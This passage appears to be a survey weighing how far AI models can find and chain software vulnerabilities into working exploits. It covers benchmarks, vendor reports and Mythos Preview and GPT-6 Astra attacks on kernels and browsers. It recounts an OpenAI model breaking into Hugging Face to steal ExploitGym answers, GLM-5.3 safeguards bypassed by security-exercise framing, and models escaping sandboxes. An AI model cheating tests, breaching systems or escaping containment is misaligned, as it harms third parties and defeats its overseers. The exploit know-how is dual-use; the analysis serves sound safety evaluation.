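Jang, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Coding Agents on Kernel Exploit Generation*, built KEX-bench from 40 public flaws, half in Linux and half in Windows. Some of the Linux flaws are used to test more than one primitive, so there are 45 tasks, 25 on Linux and 20 on Windows. In each Linux task, the agent must leak the address where the kernel's code begins, make the kernel jump to a random address, or read or overwrite a random value that the testers planted in the heap (memory that the kernel hands out in pieces on request). In each Windows task, the agent must write a given value to a given kernel address. The targets change from run to run, and a crash alone does not count as success.

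Jang and colleagues tested eight models in three harnesses, for 11 pairings in all. Each agent had one run per task, with a limit of 200 tool calls on Linux and 300 on Windows. It received the description and the patch in one version of the test, and also a proof of concept, a program that triggers the flaw, in the other. None of the models was newer than Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, so the scores were out of date when the paper appeared in September 2026.

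Opus 4.6 in Anthropic's Claude Code was the strongest of the 11 pairings. The table shows how many tasks it solved and the success rate across all pairings.

| Primitive | Tasks | Opus 4.6, no proof of concept | Opus 4.6, with one | All pairings, no proof of concept | All pairings, with one |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Address leak (Linux) | 9 | 6 | 8 | 9% | 19% |
| Control of execution (Linux) | 6 | 3 | 5 | 20% | 39% |
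| Heap read (Linux) | 6 | 3 | 6 | 9% | 26% |
| Heap write (Linux) | 4 | 2 | 4 | 14% | 41% |
| Arbitrary write (Windows) | 20 | 1 | 8 | 1% | 15% |

The agents had source code for Linux but not for Windows, the tools differed, and no primitive appears on both systems. Four to nine tasks per Linux primitive are also too few for a reliable ranking. These results therefore don't show that an arbitrary write is the hardest primitive or that Windows is the harder target.

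Without a proof of concept, most of the stronger models' failures came after they had found the flaw. Of the 25 Linux tasks, Opus 4.6 caused a confirmed kernel fault on 21 and gained the required primitive on 14, while GPT-5.4 caused a fault on 17 and gained the primitive on five. To get from a crash to a heap read, for instance, an agent has to arrange the heap so that the right object lies next to the faulty one, and often it cannot see how close it is. Weaker models tended to write programs that ran without ever reaching the flaw, or to give up with most of their budget unused. Jang and colleagues also reran five failed Windows tasks with GPT-5.4, allowing twice as many tool calls and instructing it to persist, and one succeeded at call 317.

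Repeated attempts helped GPT-5.4 far more on Linux than on Windows. Given a proof of concept, it solved an average of about ten of the 25 Linux tasks per run over five further runs, but it solved 21 at least once, so its failures there were largely due to chance. On Windows, it solved about five of 20 tasks per run and only seven at least once, so most of them seem to have been too hard for it even with repeated attempts.

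The harness mattered more here than in ExploitBench. On the Linux tasks with a proof of concept, Claude Sonnet 4.6 solved 19 of 25 in Claude Code and 10 of 25 in OpenCode, with the same instructions, tools and call limit. Most of the difference came from the nine address-leak tasks, where OpenCode solved none despite running more than twice as many programs as Claude Code. On Windows, the two harnesses performed about equally well.

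KEX-bench has a contamination problem too, because a model may have read about the flaws it uses. Only three of the 40 flaws became public after the training cutoff of any of the models, which is too few to compare old flaws with new ones. The benchmark's random targets do stop an agent from replaying an old exploit unchanged, and the grader rejected all six such replays that the testers tried.

### Why primitives do not add up to an attack

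Gemini 3.1 Pro gained primitives on 16 of these V8 flaws and Haiku 4.5 on none, but a pass-or-fail test would have scored both at zero. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos cyber capabilities overhyped* describes a similar problem with older cyber benchmarks. GPT-5.5 and Mythos Preview both scored near the maximum on those benchmarks, so the large difference in their ability to write exploits was hard to see until ExploitBench and ExploitGym appeared.

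A model that has shown every exploit primitive separately may still be unable to carry out an attack. ExploitBench credits each capability separately, and its instructions discourage agents from keeping earlier capabilities working in later submissions. One program may leak an address and another may write to memory, but a real exploit has to do both in a single run, using the leaked address in the write before anything crashes. In one run on a WebAssembly flaw, GPT-5.5 showed all 15 capabilities other than code execution, which it never reached. With coaching, Mythos Preview got outside the sandbox on 27 flaws and ran its own code on 16.

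Jang and colleagues state that KEX-bench measures isolated primitives, not chains. Most of its flaws are used for a single primitive, and where one flaw is used for two or three, each primitive is a separate task, so an agent never has to combine them. A heap write counts if it changes any of the values the testers planted, whereas an attacker has to change an object that matters, such as the record of an account's permissions.

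Code execution in ExploitBench is only part of an attack on Chrome, because the test runs V8 outside the browser. In Chrome, the attacker would still be inside the process sandbox. Lee and Brumley also do not test whether an exploit works when the attacker is unsure of the target's version, or whether it can avoid detection. Neither benchmark covers movement between machines, which work such as Incalmo studies. Even on a single machine, a model can have all the parts of an attack and fail to combine them, as happened in a Windows test.

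## Tests that require a complete exploit

ExploitBench and KEX-bench give credit for partial progress. Other tests count only a finished exploit, so the agent has to make all the parts work together in one run. How much a success means depends on which defences were turned on, and in the best-known results most of them were turned off.

### Firefox's script engine

*Partnering with Mozilla to improve Firefox's security* (Ben Asher, Lucas and colleagues, 2026) reports that Claude Opus 4.6 found 22 vulnerabilities in Firefox in two weeks, 14 of which Mozilla rated high-severity. Anthropic then asked the model to exploit what it had found, and it succeeded twice in several hundred attempts. When Carlini and colleagues repeated the experiment with Mythos Preview, it built a working exploit 181 times. In 29 more attempts it gained control of a register, a small storage slot inside the processor,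 which is a step short of running its own code.

These are counts of attempts, not of distinct flaws. According to *Firefox 147*, a description of the evaluation Anthropic built from this work, the model receives 50 categories of crash and a copy of SpiderMonkey, Firefox's JavaScript engine, to attack. The 181 exploits must therefore include many repeats, and a few easily exploited flaws could account for most of them. The gap between the two models is still far too large to be due to chance.

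The target imitated a Firefox content process, which runs a page's scripts, but lacked the sandbox and the browser's other outer defences. A success therefore corresponds only to the first stage of a real attack, and an attacker would need another vulnerability to reach the user's files.

Another of Anthropic's internal tests shows the same difference between the models when they have to find the flaws themselves. The company runs each model on about a thousand open-source projects and grades the worst crash it can cause on a five-tier scale, with full control of what the program executes as the top tier. Opus 4.6 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 caused many crashes in the two lowest tiers, but each reached the third tier only once. Mythos Preview caused 595 crashes in the two lowest tiers and took full control of ten fully patched programs.

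### ExploitGym

University researchers designed ExploitGym, which is much larger. Groups at UC Berkeley and the Max Planck Institute for Security and Privacy were each planning a test of exploitation when they learned of each other's work, according to Decipher's *Inside ExploitGym* (2026). They built the benchmark with colleagues at two other American universities. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google commented on the design and helped run some of the experiments.

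Of the 898 flaws, 520 are in ordinary programs such as the video software FFmpeg, 185 are in V8 and 193 are in the Linux kernel. The agent gets the source code, the compiled program, a description of the flaw and an input that triggers it, but not the patch. It attacks a separate copy of the target, which it can reset at any time.

In the main experiment the mitigations were off. Ordinary programs loaded at predictable addresses and had no stack canaries, V8 ran without its sandbox, and the kernel's address was not randomised. An attacker here rarely needs a second flaw to find the memory addresses an exploit requires. The experiment therefore mostly tests whether a model can build an exploit from one flaw through several primitives, and seldom whether it can combine separate flaws.

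Wang and colleagues describe one such attack in detail. It exploited a flaw in V8 that an automated testing system reported in October 2025, after GPT-5.4's training data cutoff. The five-line input supplied with the task crashed only a debugging version of the engine and produced a harmless error on the normal version. GPT-5.4 worked out which property of the input triggered the flaw and found a variant that made the normal version read past the end of an object. It built on this to read memory anywhere in the process, used that access to locate the system's own functions, and redirected the program to one of them. When the testers turned the defences back on, GPT-5.4 could no longer run its own code.

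The table shows how many secret values each model obtained in the main experiment, how many of those successes used the intended flaw, and how many of the intended-flaw successes the model could repeat with the mitigations on.

| Model | Secret values | Through the intended flaw | Ordinary programs | V8 | Kernel | With mitigations on |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos Preview | 226 | 157 | 107 | 38 | 12 | 45 |
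| GPT-5.5 | 210 | 120 | 71 | 27 | 22 | 21 |
| GPT-5.4 | 65 | 54 | 38 | 15 | 1 | 3 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 36 | 15 | 12 | 2 | 1 | 0 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 18 | 12 | 10 | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 9 | 7 | 4 | 3 | 0 | 0 |
| GLM-5.1 | 11 | 4 | 4 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Mythos Preview got in through a flaw other than the one supplied 69 times, and GPT-5.5 did so 90 times. Usually the agent found a more useful flaw near the one it was studying and switched to it. More rarely, it concluded that the supplied flaw could not be exploited and looked for a new one elsewhere in the program. Wang and colleagues regard this as an important capability in its own right, and it suggests that the models can find flaws as well as exploit them. But the targets are old versions of the software, and an agent may already have had information about some of their other flaws.

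### Mitigations and failures

Wang and colleagues turned the mitigations on and reran the tasks that each model had solved. Mythos Preview solved 45 of its 157 tasks again, which is 29% of them and 5% of the whole benchmark. GPT-5.5 solved 21 of its 120. GPT-5.4 solved three, and no other model solved any.

Some of this drop is probably chance, so the mitigations may have stopped fewer attacks than the raw difference. An agent that solves a task once will not always solve it again, even under identical conditions, and GPT-5.4's results on KEX-bench's Linux tasks varied from run to run. There was no matching rerun with the mitigations off to measure this variation.

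Not all of the surviving exploits combined several flaws. Some agents got past address randomisation by changing only the part of an address that randomisation leaves fixed and guessing the few remaining bits. Others escaped the V8 sandbox with techniques that were already public, or inferred the kernel's address from side effects of its normal operation. As in ExploitBench, V8 ran outside the browser, so the V8 exploits did not have to escape Chrome's process sandbox.

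Opus 4.7 and Gemini 3.1 Pro often failed because they stopped early after deciding that a flaw could not be exploited. Opus 4.7 spent an average of 14 minutes on a task and solved fewer than half as many tasks as the older Opus 4.6, which averaged 67 minutes. Opus 4.7 may sometimes have been right to stop, because not every task has a reference exploit and some of the flaws may not be exploitable. A score of 100% is therefore probably impossible. Some models also refused tasks on safety grounds, including GLM-5.1, which refused 23.

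The strongest models often ran out of time, GPT-5.5 on 36% of tasks and Mythos Preview on 24%. With six hours per task, Opus 4.6 reached about 15 successes in the first half hour and then made almost no progress, while Mythos Preview was still solving new tasks after two hours. Longer runs therefore mainly help models that can keep building on partial results.

The kernel was the hardest target. Many programs share its heap, so an attacker cannot easily predict the heap's layout. Many of the flaws also depend on timing that the attacker only partly controls, and a crash reveals little. GPT-5.5 solved 22 kernel tasks to Mythos Preview's 12, although it did worse on the other two targets. Across all three targets, Mythos Preview was the only model to solve 56 of the tasks, and GPT-5.5 was the only one to solve another 26. Together, all the experiments, including the six-hour runs, produced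 exploits for 239 flaws.

Including failures, GPT-5.5 cost an average of $34.55 per task, or about $260 per success, while Opus 4.6 cost about $1,300 per success.

By September 2026 the scores were much higher. OpenAI reported that GPT-6 Astra solved 42.4% of ExploitGym and GPT-5.6 Sol 30.3%. It listed Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 at 30.4%, Fable 5 at 28.4% and Claude Opus 5 at 22.0%. If Astra's score covers all 898 flaws, it exploited about 380 of them, more than the 239 that all the models in the May paper exploited between them. Mythos Preview's 157 successes amount to 17.5%, but it had a two-hour limit. OpenAI removed the limit for its own models, though it said they were fast enough that this made little difference.

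Models that anyone can download have improved too. GLM-5.1, from the Chinese company Z.ai, solved four tasks in the May paper. Its successor, GLM-5.3, solved 130 in August, according to eWeek's *China's Z.ai Claims GLM-5.3 Rivals Top US Models in Coding, Cybersecurity*, although it had six hours per task.

### From a published fix to an exploit

An attacker who wants to use a known flaw usually starts with the fix, and rarely with a triggering input as ExploitGym's agents do. A specialist can compare a program before and after an update, find the code that changed, work back to the flaw, and then attack machines that have not installed the update. In *Measuring LLMs’ impact on N-day exploits*, Xiao, Abbott and colleagues (2026) tested how much of this work Anthropic's models could do, using 18 fixes to Firefox's script engine and 21 to the Windows kernel.

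On Firefox, each model received the changed code, Mozilla's severity rating, and versions of the engine from before and after the fix. It had to produce an input that crashed only the old version. In a separate stage, the testers gave each model a crashing input and asked for an exploit that worked only on the old version and could read a random secret from a file the engine could not normally access. Each model had three attempts at each task and could use up to three million tokens per attempt.

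Windows is harder because Microsoft does not publish its source code. The model worked from the compiled files, an automatic reconstruction of the code, a list of the functions that had changed and Microsoft's short public advisory. It had an ordinary account on a virtual machine running the vulnerable version, and a complete exploit had to raise that account's privileges to SYSTEM level, which gives full control of the machine. KASLR and the kernel's other mitigations were enabled, so this was a much stricter test than ExploitGym's main experiment.

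| Target | Flaws | Mythos Preview: crashes | Mythos Preview: complete exploits | Opus 4.8: crashes | Opus 4.8: complete exploits |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Firefox script engine | 18 | 14 | 8 | 11 | 2 |
| Windows kernel | 21 | 18 | 8 | 15 | 0 |

Mythos Preview and Opus 4.8 were fairly close at causing crashes but much further apart at completing exploits. Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6 each completed one Firefox exploit, and no model except Mythos Preview completed one on Windows. The samples are small. If Mythos Preview and Opus 4.8 were equally good, the chance of a gap at least as large as the one observed would be about 6% on Firefox and about 0.3% on Windows, by Fisher's exact test.

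The models differed more in reliability than in crash counts. In a further experiment with 50 attempts per flaw, Mythos Preview crashed Firefox's engine on every attempt for seven of the 18 flaws, while Opus 4.8 and Opus 4.6 each did so for only one.

The Windows crashes took Mythos Preview about six hours and cost roughly $2,200. The eight complete exploits cost $15,700, or about $2,000 each. On Firefox, its first exploit took just under an hour and all eight took about 12 hours. Mozilla publishes fixes in its source code before shipping them to users, and the median delay for these flaws was 19 days. Windows updates reach most centrally managed computers within about a week, which gives attackers less time, but still far more than the model needed.

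Microsoft had rated 14 of the 21 Windows flaws as less likely or unlikely to be exploited. Mythos Preview caused crashes with 13 of those 14 and gained SYSTEM access through one rated unlikely. One exploit is weak evidence against the ratings as a whole. Xiao and colleagues note that the ratings reflect what human researchers find worth attempting, which is a stronger objection because a model can attempt every flaw.

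Xiao and colleagues conclude that a lone operator without specialist expertise can now turn a month of patches into exploits in an afternoon. This somewhat overstates their results. Specialists chose the flaws and prepared the test machines, and the Firefox exploits worked only against the script engine on its own. The Windows exploits require an account on the machine, so an attacker would need another way in. A browser exploit could provide one, but nobody in the study combined the two kinds of exploit.

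### Three primitives and no exploit

Opus 4.8 scored zero on Windows, but in several attempts it gained the ability to read and write anywhere in kernel memory, along with a leak that defeated KASLR. In principle, these are all the parts an attacker needs. Xiao and colleagues report that the model could not combine them to reach SYSTEM, but do not explain why.

The three primitives may never have worked together in a single run. The test machines may have made that harder, because Xiao and colleagues had configured them to crash as soon as a program triggered a memory bug. This setting makes flaws easier to confirm but may leave an exploit less room for error. The model may also have run out of budget while it was still making progress.

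It seems unlikely that AI systems are generally unable to combine primitives. Opus 4.8 finished two Firefox exploits, and the older GPT-5.4 went from a single faulty read to running its own code in V8 with the defences off. Combining primitives seems to become the hard step when the defences are on, because the attacker must then get several fragile operations right in a row.

More attempts might also have produced a complete exploit. Opus 4.8 made three attempts at each of the 21 Windows flaws, and all 63 failed, which is compatible with an average success rate anywhere from zero to about 5%. At 5%, an attacker who made 20 attempts would have about a 64% chance of at least one complete exploit.

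An agent's partial progress also matters because, as Wang and colleagues warn, skilled attackers could turn it into a complete exploit. A specialist given a working read, write and leak would have little left to do. Opus 4.8 could therefore help an expert on Windows but not a novice, and its score of zero reflects only its inability to help the novice.

### Memory, hints and self-testing

Contamination is an objection to these tests too. When Carlini and colleagues asked Mythos Preview to exploit a set of known Linux flaws, it referred in a few cases to published walkthroughs. Some of ExploitGym's kernel tasks come from a Google contest whose entries include full exploits and explanations, although many of the other tasks have no published solution. The risk grows with each new generation of models, because their training data extends further past the dates of the flaws. A model can also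 steal the answers. *OpenAI's accidental cyberattack against Hugging Face is science fiction that happened* (Willison, 2026) recounts how an OpenAI model broke into the systems of the AI company Hugging Face in July 2026 to take ExploitGym's solutions.

The Windows half of the N-day study best answers this objection, because all 21 flaws date from January and February 2026, after the training data of every tested model ends. The models could still draw on general knowledge of Windows exploitation, as any human attacker can.

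Another concern is that both tests pointed the agent to the flaw. This is realistic for attacks on unpatched machines, because attackers can also get the fix.

Anthropic also chose the flaws for the N-day study, ran the models and graded the results. Its graders recompiled each Windows exploit from the model's source code and ran it from an ordinary account on a fresh virtual machine the agent had never used. A second agent then read the record of the attempt, checked that the attack used the assigned flaw and looked for tampering. These checks make a false success unlikely, but they would not reveal whether the choice of flaws or the design of the harness happened to suit Mythos Preview.

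ExploitGym is more independent, but Anthropic also ran the trials of Opus 4.6 and Mythos Preview there. Cheng and colleagues state that all models had identical prompts, whereas Wang and colleagues report that Mythos Preview had an additional file of instructions. For most models, two AI judges, GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.6, decided whether an exploit had used the intended flaw, and people settled disagreements. For the two models that Anthropic ran, Opus 4.6 was the only judge. In a check against human experts on 58 attempts, it made two mistakes, both times accepting an exploit that had used an unrelated flaw. At that error rate, about five of Mythos Preview's 157 successes would have been wrongly accepted, which would not change its rank.

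Epoch AI, an outside group, ran a test that addresses both the self-testing and the missing sandbox. *AI can turn public security fixes into working exploits* (Ament, Edelman and Barry, 2026) describes how it tested GLM 5.3 on complete releases of Firefox. To succeed, the model had to build a web page that would read a file on the visitor's computer and send it to the attacker as soon as the page loaded. It had only basic tools and the information that was public on the day of each release. According to *Offenes Modell macht Patches zu Exploits* (Cornelißen, 2026), the model first had to recognise which code changes were security fixes, because Mozilla describes them as ordinary improvements when it publishes the code.

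GLM 5.3 succeeded against all six Firefox versions that were current between 17 September and 26 October 2026. In one attempt, it used a flaw revealed by a fix to read and change memory inside the browser. Firefox's other protections still kept it from the file, so it added stages until the attack worked. Against the most recent versions, every successful attack combined a flaw from a published fix with one that nobody had published. Opus 4.8 had failed on Windows when combining its primitives, but GLM 5.3, a freely available model, completed that stage against a browser with its defences on.

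The six successes are not independent, though, because the attacks on the recent versions seem to have used the same unpublished flaw, which Mozilla fixed in Firefox 159 after Ament and colleagues reported it. Each successful attack cost about $1,000 in computing, but the whole Firefox project cost more than $100,000, including the construction of a realistic offline test environment. The attacks read files and could have stolen saved passwords, which is serious, but they did not gain control over the whole machine.

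The group spent about $100,000 more on similar attacks on Chrome, which failed. Ament and colleagues caution that better prompts or a stronger model might succeed. Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues' *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* (2026) reports that Anthropic had separately found that GLM-5.3 could build complete exploits, and had bypassed its safeguards with simple techniques in at least 64% of simulated tests. The Epoch AI researchers described the work to the model as a security exercise, and it never refused.

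## Reported attack chains against current software

Epoch AI's attacks on Firefox started from published fixes. Anthropic and OpenAI report chains against current software with its defences on, built mostly from flaws their models found. Contamination matters less here, because a model can't have read about a flaw that nobody had found. But the companies choose which results to describe, whereas a benchmark's tasks are set in advance and every failure counts. The companies also have to withhold the details until the maintainers have fixed the flaws.

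### Kernel exploits that ran unaided

Carlini and colleagues report nearly a dozen cases in which Mythos Preview, working on its own, found two, three or sometimes four flaws in the Linux kernel and combined them to give an ordinary account full control of the machine. In the chain they outline, one flaw revealed where the kernel was in memory, a second let the model read the contents of an important record, and a third let it write to memory that the kernel had already released. They do not report how many attempts these successes took, what they cost, or how many distinct flaws were involved. If the same leak was used in several chains, the model made fewer independent discoveries than the number of exploits suggests.

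In a second experiment, on known flaws, the number of attempts is known. The researchers gave Mythos Preview a list of 100 memory flaws reported in the Linux kernel in 2024 and 2025 and asked it to pick those that looked exploitable. It chose 40. For each, they asked it to write a privilege escalation exploit, using other flaws if necessary. More than half of the attempts succeeded, with no help after the first prompt. That is at least 21 exploits, or 21% of the original list, but an unknown number of them used only one flaw.

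In ExploitGym, the same model solved only 6% of the kernel tasks, even with the mitigations off. Here it chose its own targets, could use additional flaws and had more time, with one of the exploits taking most of a day.

That exploit is the only Linux chain that Carlini and colleagues explain in full. Mythos Preview used one known flaw to read kernel memory, which did not give it any privileges, and then used a second known flaw to change what its own account could do. The work cost under $2,000. The exploit would work only on a target that lacks the fixes for both flaws and grants a network-administration permission that most hardened machines disable. Carlini and colleagues state that all the exploits in their post ran against a fully hardened system, which can be true of this one only if they mean the kernel's mitigations and not the machine's configuration. They also say they have zero-day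 exploits of similar complexity that need no special permission.

The researchers spent several days checking this exploit and one other by hand. They are not kernel developers and expect their explanation to contain mistakes, but they are much more confident that the exploits work.

### Who built the browser chains

Carlini and colleagues report that Mythos Preview found and exploited flaws in every major browser, and that one of its exploits combined four flaws to escape both the renderer's sandbox and the operating system's. How much of this the model did alone is less clear than it is for the kernel.

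The model built initial exploits for several browsers on its own, and staff then helped it make them more serious. In one case, they extended the exploit so that a malicious site could read another site's data, such as data from the visitor's bank. In another, they combined the exploit with a sandbox escape and a privilege escalation to make a web page that let the attacker write to the operating system's kernel as soon as somebody visited it. Carlini and colleagues do not say who found the flaws used for the sandbox escape and privilege escalation.

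They also don't say whether the four-flaw chain is the same attack as this web page. Elsewhere in the post, they list an exploit that escapes a browser's sandbox among those the model wrote autonomously. So the model may have built a complete browser chain alone, or it may have built the first stage and needed help with the rest. The difference matters because if staff chose which exploit to extend and in what direction, they did some of the planning that makes a chain hard to build, and an attacker without their experience might not have got past the first stage.

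Some Anthropic engineers with no formal security training asked Mythos Preview in the evening to find a flaw that would let them run code on a machine over a network, and by morning it had produced a working exploit. This is not evidence about chains, because such an exploit can rely on a single flaw in unusually exposed code, as the FreeBSD exploit did.

### Where Mythos Preview failed

Mythos Preview found many Linux flaws that an attacker could trigger from another machine, but after several thousand scans of the kernel's code, it had not managed to exploit any of them remotely. Carlini and colleagues attribute this to the kernel's layered defences. An attacker with an account on the machine can run programs that probe the kernel and observe its responses, whereas a remote attacker can usually only send data. Most of the local chains began with a step that revealed something about memory,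 which is much harder to do remotely. The remote attack on FreeBSD's file server was the exception because it needed no such step.

But the several thousand scans were searches for flaws, and the post doesn't give the number of attempts to exploit the flaws they found, so it is unclear how much effort went into exploiting them.

The second failure concerned a virtual machine monitor, the software that separates cloud customers who share a computer. Its developers used a memory-safe language, but software that interacts directly with hardware needs a few sections without the language's protections. In one of these, Mythos Preview found a flaw that let a customer's virtual machine write to the host's memory. This would be enough to crash the host, and Carlini and colleagues think it could serve as one step in a chain, but the model could not turn it into a working exploit.

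Some chains only crash the target machine. One example is the 27-year-old OpenBSD flaw, which consisted of two bugs. The first, a missing check, was harmless by itself but let an attacker reach a second bug in code that would otherwise never run. Combining them took careful reasoning.

Based on these results, Carlini and colleagues distinguish defences that make an attack tedious from defences that impose a hard barrier. They expect the first kind to weaken, because a model run at large scale gets through tedious work quickly. They count KASLR as a hard barrier, but their own kernel chains got past it with a leak, so it seems more like a defence that requires the attacker to find one extra flaw. Whether that stops a model depends on how easily the model finds leaks, and Mythos Preview often found them on Linux when it had a local account.

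### OpenAI's tests of GPT-6 Astra

Anthropic's browser work leaves open how much a model can do without expert guidance, which OpenAI set out to test before releasing GPT-6 Astra in September 2026. People who use AI to look for flaws usually point it at a promising part of the code and stop it from pursuing dead ends. In OpenAI's tests, experts could supervise the model for safety and check its results, but they could not offer ideas or influence the direction of its research. Astra received a goal, the target's source code and builds, and standard tools such as debuggers. It worked in Codex with web access and could run up to 64 copies of itself as assistants.

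The first target was a widely used browser. Astra took 29 hours to build a chain of previously unknown flaws that escaped the sandbox and ran code on the computer. The experts then found that this build lacked some of the mitigations in the released product. They asked Astra to adapt the exploit to the official stable version, and it succeeded after 12 more hours. Opening an HTML file in the browser was enough to trigger the attack. The adaptation took less than half as long as the original work, so the missing mitigations were probably not the main obstacle. This is the clearest report so far of a model building a complete browser chain without expert guidance.

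The second target was an operating system kernel in a hardened configuration. Within 12 hours, Astra found several unknown flaws and wrote an exploit that gave an ordinary account full control. OpenAI's two accounts of this result disagree. In its announcement of 1 September, OpenAI wrote that the model had combined multiple flaws into a privilege escalation chain. In the system card two days later, it reported that Astra found multiple flaws and used one of them to finish the exploit. The later account is more specific, so the attack probably depended on a single flaw, though the model may still have had to build several primitives from it. On that reading, the result is not evidence of combining separate bugs, and it belongs with the FreeBSD exploit rather than Anthropic's kernel chains.

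OpenAI doesn't name either product, and it withholds the configurations and details of how the exploits worked. It describes the targets as software "including" a browser and a kernel, so it's unclear whether Astra attacked other software and failed. It also doesn't say how many times it ran each test. The two successes therefore show that Astra can do this, but not how often it succeeds.

The reported attack chains also bear on OpenAI's rating of Astra as "Critical" under its safety framework. A model can reach that level by finding and exploiting unknown flaws of every severity in many hardened critical systems without human help. The chains involve only two targets, which is not many, but OpenAI's case also rests on its benchmarks, including the replacement for ExploitBench in which Astra used two unknown V8 flaws.

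Another of those benchmarks, Sandbox Bench, tests whether models can break through the first layer of containment, such as the software that runs untrusted code or reads untrusted files. OpenAI modelled its 22 challenges on its own internal systems, and all but one depend on flaws that were unknown when it built the test. Astra solved ten of them and GPT-5.6 Sol solved one. Astra did best on the programs that run code, breaking out of four of five, and solved five of the fourteen challenges on programs that read files. In OpenAI's real systems, several further layers stand behind each of these programs, so breaking out of one would be only one step in a longer attack.

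### FrontierCyber's four levels

Irregular's *FrontierCyber* describes a benchmark that attempts to measure how often models succeed at attacking real software. Each challenge gives the model a real product, such as a phone, a database or a browser, with no planted vulnerabilities. Irregular sets the starting position and the goal, such as reading a particular file or keeping access after a reboot, and the model chooses the route. To prove success, the model must retrieve a hidden value that it can obtain only by reaching the goal. Because the products change, Irregular compares models only on the same snapshot of the benchmark. Some challenges use old versions with known flaws, so not every success involves discovering a new vulnerability.

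Nobody knows in advance how hard such a challenge is, or whether it has a solution. Irregular estimates difficulty from features such as the strength of the mitigations, the amount of earlier scrutiny and the likely length of the chain, and groups the challenges into four bands. The results for OpenAI's models come from Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* and from OpenAI's system card.

| Predicted difficulty | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
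|---|---|---|
| Easy | 14% | 63% |
| Medium | 15% | 30% |
| Hard | 17% | 39% |
| Elite (7 challenges) | 0% | 0% |
| All 226 challenges | 15% | 38% |

The predictions are not very good. Sol did about equally well on the three lower bands, and Astra solved more of the Hard challenges than of the Medium ones. Irregular warns that any single challenge's score may be wrong, but here whole bands are out of order. Solving a Hard challenge therefore does not show that a model built a long chain.

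The Elite band seems to be harder. If its challenges were as difficult as the Hard ones, Astra would have had only about a 3% chance of failing all seven. Sol's failure is much weaker evidence, since its chance would have been about 27%. Seven challenges are too few to determine Astra's limit, and its failures are consistent with it being able to solve up to about a third of such challenges.

Irregular describes three of Astra's successes, and none appears to combine separate flaws. In one, the model found a memory flaw in a widely used database system and ran its own code with the database's privileges. In another, it ran code through a browser's script engine, but Irregular had turned off the browser's content sandbox, so a real attacker would also have needed to escape the sandbox. In the third, an app with permission only to read text messages on an up-to-date phone gained the ability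 to change and delete them. When it introduced the benchmark, Irregular mentioned one chain, in which an unnamed model combined several flaws on a phone to reach private information. It has not published a count of such chains.

Irregular's other tests show more clearly what changed between the two models. On small, self-contained tasks that involved finding and exploiting flaws, Sol succeeded 85% of the time and Astra 100%. On ten long scenarios that required a model to plan a whole operation and recover from setbacks, the average success rate rose from 27% for Sol to 59% for Astra. The step model predicts a pattern like this.

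Irregular concludes that Astra did not successfully attack any fully hardened target, while OpenAI reports two successful attacks on hardened software. They can both be right, because Irregular doesn't define "fully hardened" and its report gives no time or token limits for the runs. Astra may have had far fewer resources in those runs than the 64 assistants and 41 hours used for the browser chain. A difference in models is an unlikely explanation, since Irregular worked with OpenAI on the evaluation and had access to the same model. An attacker with only enough resources for a standard run should probably expect results closer to Irregular's.

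### Accounts from outside the AI companies

Hacktron, a security company, published a detailed account of building an exploit chain with an older model, Claude Opus 4.6. The chain targeted the copy of Chrome included in the desktop app of Discord, a chat program. That copy was nine major versions out of date, and Discord's main window ran without a process sandbox, so two flaws were enough, one to corrupt memory inside the script engine and one to escape the engine's own sandbox.

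The work took a week and $2,283 in model fees. Over 22 sessions, Claude tried 27 approaches that failed, and a Hacktron researcher spent about 20 hours getting it unstuck. The researcher says this help consisted of noticing when Claude was going in circles, ending hopeless sessions and steering it towards better targets, and never included explaining how to exploit anything.

The researcher chose both flaws, and choosing flaws that fit together is a large part of building a chain. Claude had explored the first without realising it was the easier option, and the second was a known sandbox bypass from Chromium's public bug tracker. Claude then wrote the first stage in about a day, working from the published fix with no public exploit to copy. The whole chain took four days. To deliver it, an attacker would also have needed a flaw in Discord's website. Attacking apps that keep the sandbox on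 would have required a third exploit, which the researcher gave up on for lack of patience.

Hacktron's account is useful because it describes the work a person had to do. Mythos Preview and Astra reportedly did the same work on their own, which would be a considerable advance in a few months.

Mozilla has published more about the later stages of browser attack chains than anyone else. *Behind the Scenes Hardening Firefox with Claude Mythos Preview* reports that the model identified 271 of the bugs fixed in Firefox 150, and that Mozilla rated 180 of them high-severity. Mozilla also published a dozen bug reports early, choosing them somewhat arbitrarily from different parts of the browser. At least four describe sandbox escapes that start from a process the attacker already controls.

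Mozilla gets such reports by letting the model assume that the first stage of an attack has succeeded. The model may alter Firefox's source code, as long as the altered code runs only inside the sandboxed process, and must then find a route into the privileged parent process. This is a sensible way to look for escapes, and Mozilla's bug bounty programme has similar rules for human researchers. But the resulting reports cover only the second stage of an attack, and one of the published reports also depends on a third, hypothetical flaw in an image decoder.

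Mozilla rates a bug high-severity when it produces certain kinds of memory error, on the assumption that somebody with enough determination could exploit it. It generally doesn't build exploits to see whether a bug would be useful to an attacker, so its count of 180 high-severity bugs is not a count of exploits. The practice makes sense for a company that wants to spend its time on fixes, but it means that Mozilla's figures, which are the best confirmed in this area, provide little evidence about chaining.

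In earlier years, human researchers had escaped the sandbox several times by tampering with shared objects that the parent process relied on. Mozilla changed the design so that nobody could modify those objects by default, rather than fixing each case. In Mozilla's logs, the models tried this route repeatedly, and the change stopped them every time. This fits the idea that hard barriers hold up better against models than tedious ones do. It is better evidence than the KASLR case because the models had ample opportunity to find a way round.

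Cloudflare, another early user of Mythos Preview, named chaining as one of the two abilities that set the model apart. It reported that the model could join minor bugs, which would otherwise have sat in a backlog, into one serious exploit. Cheng and colleagues likewise say that the model's ability to combine primitives worried Anthropic most. However, Cloudflare doesn't report how many chains Mythos Preview built in its fifty-odd repositories, how many of them combined separate flaws, or how often the model tried and failed.

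Some maintainers of widely used software have also become more impressed by AI-written bug reports. Willison quotes Greg Kroah-Hartman of the Linux kernel, who described a sudden change from obviously wrong reports to real ones, and Daniel Stenberg of the file-transfer tool curl, who was spending hours a day on such reports. Their comments are about finding flaws, which is necessary but far from sufficient for building an attack chain.

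### Checking the claims

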